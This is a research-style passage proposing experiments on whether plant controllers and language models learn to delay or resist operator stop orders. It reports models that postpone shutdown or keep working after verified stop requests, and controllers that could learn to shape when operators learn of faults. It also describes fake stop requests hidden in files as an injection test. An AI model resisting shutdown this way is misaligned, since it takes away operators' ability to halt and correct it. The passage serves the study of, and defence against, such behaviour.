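A narrow controller is therefore safer mainly because it has few inputs and few actions. Even a valve controller can meet all three conditions if its simulator includes operators who order a stop when readings get worse. It might learn to avoid operating conditions in which operators often step in, such as a difficult startup, or to shut down more slowly. If an engineer later lets the controller adjust alarm settings and keeps training it with those simulated operators, it can also learn to influence when they find out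 about a fault.

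## Testing for shutdown avoidance in a simulated plant

No published study appears to have tested whether a controller trained in a plant simulator learns to delay an operator's stop. The reactor experiment below is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are predictions.

### Precedents in grid worlds

Researchers have tried parts of the idea in grid worlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small board. In one task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent can disable its off switch by taking a longer path to its goal.

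*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup closer to the plant problem. The agents collect coins on boards of up to 25 squares, can see how many steps remain until shutdown, and can press a button that delays it. On one board, shutdown comes after two steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button gives the agent one more step, which is enough to reach a coin worth 4.

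The researchers compared ordinary agents with agents whose reward shrinks when they keep choosing the same run length. For example, if an agent chooses the longer run four times in a row, the program multiplies its reward on the fifth run by 0.81 for choosing the longer run again and by 1.23 for switching. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. On 200 new boards, the agents trained with this shrinking reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing the two run lengths equally often. They also scored 11% to 18% higher than ordinary agents on a measure of usefulness.

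Neither measure suits a plant. An agent gets the highest neutrality score by pressing the button half the time, whereas operators want a controller never to interfere with a stop order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the usefulness score compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. On the board described above, an agent that presses the button half the time can get full marks while collecting an average of 3 coins instead of 4.

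Time on these boards is valuable because it lets the agent reach more coins, so the experiment can't show whether a constant reward for running is enough to make an agent delay a stop. The two diagnostic tasks of Freire and colleagues reverse the sign of a constant reward, but they have no operator or plant. The proposed experiment changes the sign of the reward and includes a delay button in a simulated reactor.

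### The reactor and its operator

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for a suitable plant, a cooled stirred-tank reactor. The controller adjusts the feed and the heat flow every three minutes to keep a product's concentration at its target. It receives two concentrations and the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket. An episode ends if the reactor leaves its limits, including an upper temperature limit of 200 °C, which would serve as the trip.

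Their simulator has no operator, and its reward is never positive. The experiment would make four changes:

- The reward is minus the control error, scaled so that a well-run reactor earns close to 0 a step, plus an offset of −1, 0 or +1. Every trip costs 200, so no controller gains by tripping the reactor.
- At each step without a pending order, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the operator orders a stop, whatever the state of the reactor. The stop follows 50 steps later, or two and a half hours, and the controller sees the countdown.
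- One extra action postpones the stop by 50 steps, once per order, and another carries it out immediately. Either action costs 3, 20 or 60 in reward, to represent lost output. Some versions of the experiment have neither action.
- The program treats trips and ordered stops as terminations, as truncations or as outages followed by a simulated restart. An outage lasts 20 steps, or an hour, and each idle step earns 1 less than good running.

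The action that stops the reactor immediately is there to detect termination bias. Without it, a controller that benefited from ending the episode could end it only by tripping the reactor. The design also meets the three conditions for resistance, because shutdown orders occur in training, the countdown predicts the stop, and the postponing action changes when the stop happens.

When an episode is truncated as the countdown reaches zero, the learning target includes V(s′), the estimated value of the next state. The simulation never continues from a state in which a stop is due, so the network would have no data from which to learn this value. The program should clear the countdown before computing V(s′), so that the estimate is for the same reactor with no order pending.

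PPO is a better choice for the main runs than SAC, the algorithm Tian and colleagues use. SAC's bonus for random actions also ends at a termination, so an offset of 0 would not mean a reward of 0. PPO normally keeps its bonus for random actions out of the learning target.

### What the controllers should do

Suppose that the offset is +1, stops are terminations and the reactor is about to stop. Postponing the stop adds 50 steps with a reward of 1 each, which are worth

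1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹ = (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/0.01 ≈ 39.5.

A controller should therefore give up to 39.5 units of reward to postpone the stop. It does best to wait until the last step before the stop, because when the order arrives, the extra running time is still 50 steps away and is worth only 23.9.

With an offset of −1, the same 50 steps are worth −39.5, so the controller should never postpone a stop and should accept a penalty of up to 39.5 to stop immediately when the order arrives.

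If training treats stops as truncations, the algorithm values the stopped reactor as if it were still running. Avoiding or seeking a stop then doesn't change the return, so the controller should not give up reward to do either.

When the simulation includes a restart, postponing a shutdown has some value because an outage reduces production. Twenty idle steps reduce discounted reward by 18.2, or by about 21.8 counting later outages, which also move back. A 50-step delay lowers the weight of these losses by 39.5%, which reduces the total loss by about 8.6. The offset doesn't affect this figure because it applies to both idle and running steps.

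The table gives the predictions for γ = 0.99. The last column applies to versions without the two extra actions.

| Handling of stops | Offset | Most the controller should pay to postpone | Most it should pay to stop immediately | Total loss from a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | +1 | 39.5 | 0 | about 280 |
| Termination | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 200 |
| Termination | −1 | 0 | 39.5 | about 120 |
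| Truncation | Any | 0 | 0 | about 200 |
| Simulated restart | Any | 8.6 | 0 | about 217 |

Penalties of 3, 20 and 60 separate these cases. Controllers trained with termination and an offset of +1 should postpone stops at penalties of 3 and 20 but not 60. Controllers trained with a simulated restart should postpone only at a penalty of 3, whatever the offset. All others should never postpone. The predictions for an offset of 0 allow for a small control error, but if errors reduced the reward by more than about 0.08 a step, stopping immediately would be worth accepting a penalty of 3.

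The last column lists predictions of how close to the limit the reactor will run. When a trip ends the episode, an offset of +1 makes the continuation value about 80. The controller loses this as well as the penalty of 200, so a trip lowers its return by about 280. With an offset of −1, the continuation value is about −80, and escaping it reduces the net loss from a trip to about 120. Suppose that running the reactor hotter improves control but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trip at each step. The controller should accept that risk for a gain of about 0.12 per step if the offset is −1, but only for a gain of about 0.28 if the offset is +1.

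### Measures and controls

The main measure is the share of orders that the controller postpones. PPO chooses actions partly at random, so even a controller with no reason to postpone will sometimes do it. The experiment therefore needs a control version in which the countdown appears just as often but stops come at unrelated times, and the two extra actions reduce reward but do nothing else. The difference between the two versions measures how much of the behavior depends on the stop.

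The other measures are the number of trips per 1,000 running steps and the distance from the limit, such as the gap between 200 °C and the temperature the reactor exceeds 1% of the time. These show whether the offset also affects ordinary control, and they can also be used in versions without the extra actions.

Results should include the spread over random seeds, the numbers that set a training run's starting network and random events. A controller may face thousands of orders in testing, but it comes from a single training run, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. Tian and colleagues used five seeds. If the offset made no difference, the probability that all five controllers with one offset would postpone more often than all five with another would be 1 in 252. With ten seeds for each offset, it would be 1 in 184,756.

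The design has 36 versions, 27 of which include the extra actions and each need a control. With ten seeds each, the versions and controls make 630 training runs. Tian and colleagues' method takes 0.037 seconds a step on a laptop, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about an hour, and the whole experiment about 27 days on one machine. PPO should be faster because it doesn't need the optimisation that their method performs at each step.

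Untrained controllers could be hard to test because their episodes usually end before they receive an order, let alone learn what postponing it does. Without safety measures, SAC left the reactor's limits in an average of 99 of its first 100 training episodes. Researchers should measure a controller's behavior only once trips have become rare, and should report how many orders it received in training.

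### Retraining with a different offset

The same design can rule out the incentive. A designer trains the controller twice, changing the offset and keeping everything else the same, including the trip payoff. Because the offset doesn't change which running states are better than others, a well-trained controller should behave the same way both times. If it trips more often, runs closer to a limit or postpones more stops with one of the offsets, the likely cause is the value the simulator assigns to the end of an episode.

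Any designer with a plant simulator can run the test using only trips and distances from limits, without an operator or a postponing action. The two offsets should be just large enough to make the reward for normal running positive in one case and negative in the other. Very large offsets can disrupt training by themselves, as Wan and colleagues found with an offset of 100.

If behavior changes with the offset, the designer can simulate the outage and restart, then repeat the test. The controller passes if its behavior varies no more between offsets than it usually does between seeds. In the reactor experiment, controllers trained with either truncation or simulated restart should pass.

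A controller that passes may still interfere with stop orders. With a simulated restart, it should still give up as much as 8.6 to postpone a stop, because stopping loses production. The reactor could also test the combination suggested earlier, with a simulated outage after a trip and truncation at a stop order. The controller should then give up nothing to postpone an order but still lose about 218 in a trip.

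### What a null result leaves open

If the controllers don't postpone stops more often than the controls, they may never have learned what the action does. The version with termination, an offset of +1 and a penalty of 3 tests for this, because a controller there should gain 36.5 each time it postpones a stop. If controllers ignore the action even in that version, the experiment is too weak to show that the incentive is absent in the other versions.

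A null result also applies only to the discount factor tested. With γ = 0.9, a 50-step postponement is worth 9.95, so no controller should give up 20 in reward for it, but with γ = 0.999 the same postponement is worth 48.8.

Giving a controller new actions can also change the result. No controller in the experiment should give up 60 in reward to postpone a stop. But a controller trained with termination and an offset of +1 should give up 60 to cancel the order altogether, because cancelling it would be worth about 80. An engineer who later gives a controller access to alarm settings or messages therefore has to repeat the test.

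A penalty for the stop itself can also cause avoidance, whatever the offset. Such a penalty led some Lunar Lander policies in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* to stay away from the ground. If every ordered stop in the reactor carried a penalty of 100, postponing it by 50 steps would reduce the discounted penalty by 39.5 at any offset, even under truncation. Retraining with a different offset would then not change the avoidance. The control with meaningless announcements would still reveal it, because controllers would postpone real stops more often than fake ones.

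Finally, the result applies only to situations similar to those in training. Krakovna and Kramar's argument is about goals that produce the right behavior throughout training and different behavior only in new situations, so passing the test doesn't answer it.

### Reasoning models on the Tennessee Eastman process

Some newer controllers are language models, which learn most of their behavior from text and from training on other tasks before they are used on the plant. If engineers use such a model without further training, the simulator's reward and termination flag have no effect on it, and retraining with a different offset doesn't apply. Engineers can find out how it responds to a stop only by observing it.

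Alhazmi tested three language models on the Tennessee Eastman process in July 2026, without training them for the task. The model supervised the ordinary control loops, which kept running. It ran whenever a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode. Each time, it received a summary of the plant's condition and could try out an action in a simulator that didn't include the actual disturbance. It then had to give a diagnosis and choose one action.

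The model could change a target, switch on one of two protective control functions, start a prepared procedure such as a 50% production cut, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. It couldn't move valves directly. A separate program checked each proposed action against fixed limits and checked some of them against a six-hour simulation as well.

The test used 13 scenarios with three noise seeds each, making 39 episodes. Five scenarios needed no intervention. In another five, the basic control loops always tripped the plant. In the remaining three, the basic loops couldn't follow a change in the required product mix. The reference controller is a conventional one designed for this plant, with both protective functions switched on.

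| Supervisor | Trips in 39 episodes | Orderly shutdowns | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Not available | None |
| Reference controller | 0 | Not available | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 0 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 0 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 0 | $0.07 |

The models kept the plant running very well. When Alhazmi removed the program that checked the models' proposals, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort still avoided a trip in all 39 episodes. A fixed table of rules kept the plant within its limits equally well, so the task didn't require a language model. However, the rules identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 episodes that would otherwise have ended in a trip, while Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort identified it in all 15.

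In 156 episodes, no model ordered a shutdown. This is weak evidence about their willingness to stop, since no scenario required it and the reference controller had kept the plant running in every episode. The scoring also counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip. The prompt included the instruction to "verify-before-shutdown" and a statement that a disturbance expected to peak below the limit was not a reason to stop. The models could also cut production instead of shutting down, and often did. In the scenarios where basic control failed, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% below the reference controller's level.

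The three trips are slightly more informative. Each time, the liquid level in the stripper crossed a limit after a series of actions that had all passed the program's checks. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed the fault in one episode. GLM-5.2 caused the other two, once by intervening in a disturbance that would have corrected itself and once by abandoning a correct diagnosis. In a real plant, an orderly shutdown might have been better than any of these trips, but no model ordered one. The models may have been too reluctant to stop, or they may not have seen the trip coming, since their simulator could wrongly forecast a safe outcome.

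The experiment also never included an order to stop, so it tested whether a model would shut the plant down on its own initiative, not whether it would obey an operator. A better test of initiative would add faults that no available action can correct and count an orderly shutdown in those cases as a success. It would also compare prompts with and without the instruction to verify before shutting down. Testing compliance requires shutdown orders, including some given while the plant is running normally.

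### Giving a language model an order to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, provide a method that could work for plants. They take a recording of an AI system at work, cut it off at some point, insert a request to stop and let a model respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using programming and command-line tasks.

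The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with software developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Some models continued even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine. In the conversations with developers, 61% of the failures came after this confirmation.

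To apply this to a plant, researchers could take recordings from Alhazmi's experiment and insert an operator's order at different points. The option to postpone matches the postponing action in the reactor experiment but wouldn't capture every delay. In the bug and command-line tests, most models that failed to comply carried on working instead of choosing to postpone or refuse. In a plant, carrying on is harder to recognise because an orderly shutdown requires many changes of target. The test should therefore compare the time the plant takes to stop with the time a standard shutdown procedure takes.

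The wording and timing of orders also matter. When models failed to comply on the bug tasks, they said in 14% of responses that the work was nearly finished. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on those tasks rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end. The same problem could arise in a plant that makes its product in batches, so a test should include orders given shortly before a batch is complete.

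A plant controller also has to ignore fake orders. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that models read during command-line tasks, and the models had no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, and Qwen stopped for none. But Qwen ignored 47.5% of the genuine requests on these tasks when it couldn't check signatures. A plant test that used only genuine orders would favor a model that anyone could shut down with a fake one.

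What the order stops also matters. An operator can shut down the plant while the model keeps running, or switch off the model and leave the plant to its basic control loops. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) made a similar distinction in tests of a very small language model, using scenarios that covered the shutdown of the model itself, the shutdown of another process, and two kinds of task without a shutdown. A plant test could include orders to stop the plant, to switch off the model, to stop a neighbouring unit and to change the production rate. If a model delays only when ordered to switch itself off, production losses are unlikely to be the reason.

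A post on a later version of Cullen and colleagues' work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes tests in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurs. Training with the reward for varied run lengths reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. A plant simulator's reward can also change how a language model responds, so engineers who train one further in a simulator should compare different offsets again.

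### Certifying a controller before deployment

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether a trained controller is safe enough to use. Operators first write a "deployment contract", which specifies the conditions the controller must handle and the highest acceptable failure rate. The method then produces one of three decisions: deploy, reject or abstain. If the decision is to abstain, a conventional controller runs the plant.

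In each simulated scenario, the controller receives the score

f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t/H),

where v is the rate of limit violations, c measures the worst outcomes, t is the recovery time and H is the length of the episode. A score below 0.8 is a failure, and a controller that fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios is unsafe. Running every scenario would take too long, so the method concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. It needs about 152 simulation runs per controller, and a small neural network uses the results to estimate the risk that the controller is unsafe.

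The method then adds a safety margin to this estimate. To set the margin, Jang and colleagues applied the network to 500 other controllers whose safety they had measured separately, and recorded how far it underestimated the risk. They chose a margin that covered the underestimate for about 90% of those controllers. A new controller passes only if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most 5%.

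The method was tested on a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers on average. On the Tennessee Eastman process alone, 5.1% of the deployed controllers were unsafe.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures that the probability of a controller being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. If the method deployed only half of all controllers, up to 20% of the deployed ones could be unsafe. The guarantee also depends on the simulator and the contract. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe controllers among those deployed rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% if the researchers kept updating the margin.

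The score doesn't measure how a controller responds to stop orders. A controller that postponed every order could pass easily, since it might never violate a limit. Operators could add stop orders to the contract's scenarios, but adding a term for delays to the score might not be enough. If that term had a weight of 0.2, an otherwise perfect controller could delay every order as long as possible and still score 0.8, which is not a failure, so prompt compliance would have to be a separate requirement.

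The guarantee also depends on the new controller coming from the same pool as the 500 used to set the margin, which differed only in their training settings and random seeds. A controller trained with a different reward offset may fail in different ways, and a language model almost certainly would. Either would need a margin based on controllers of its own kind.
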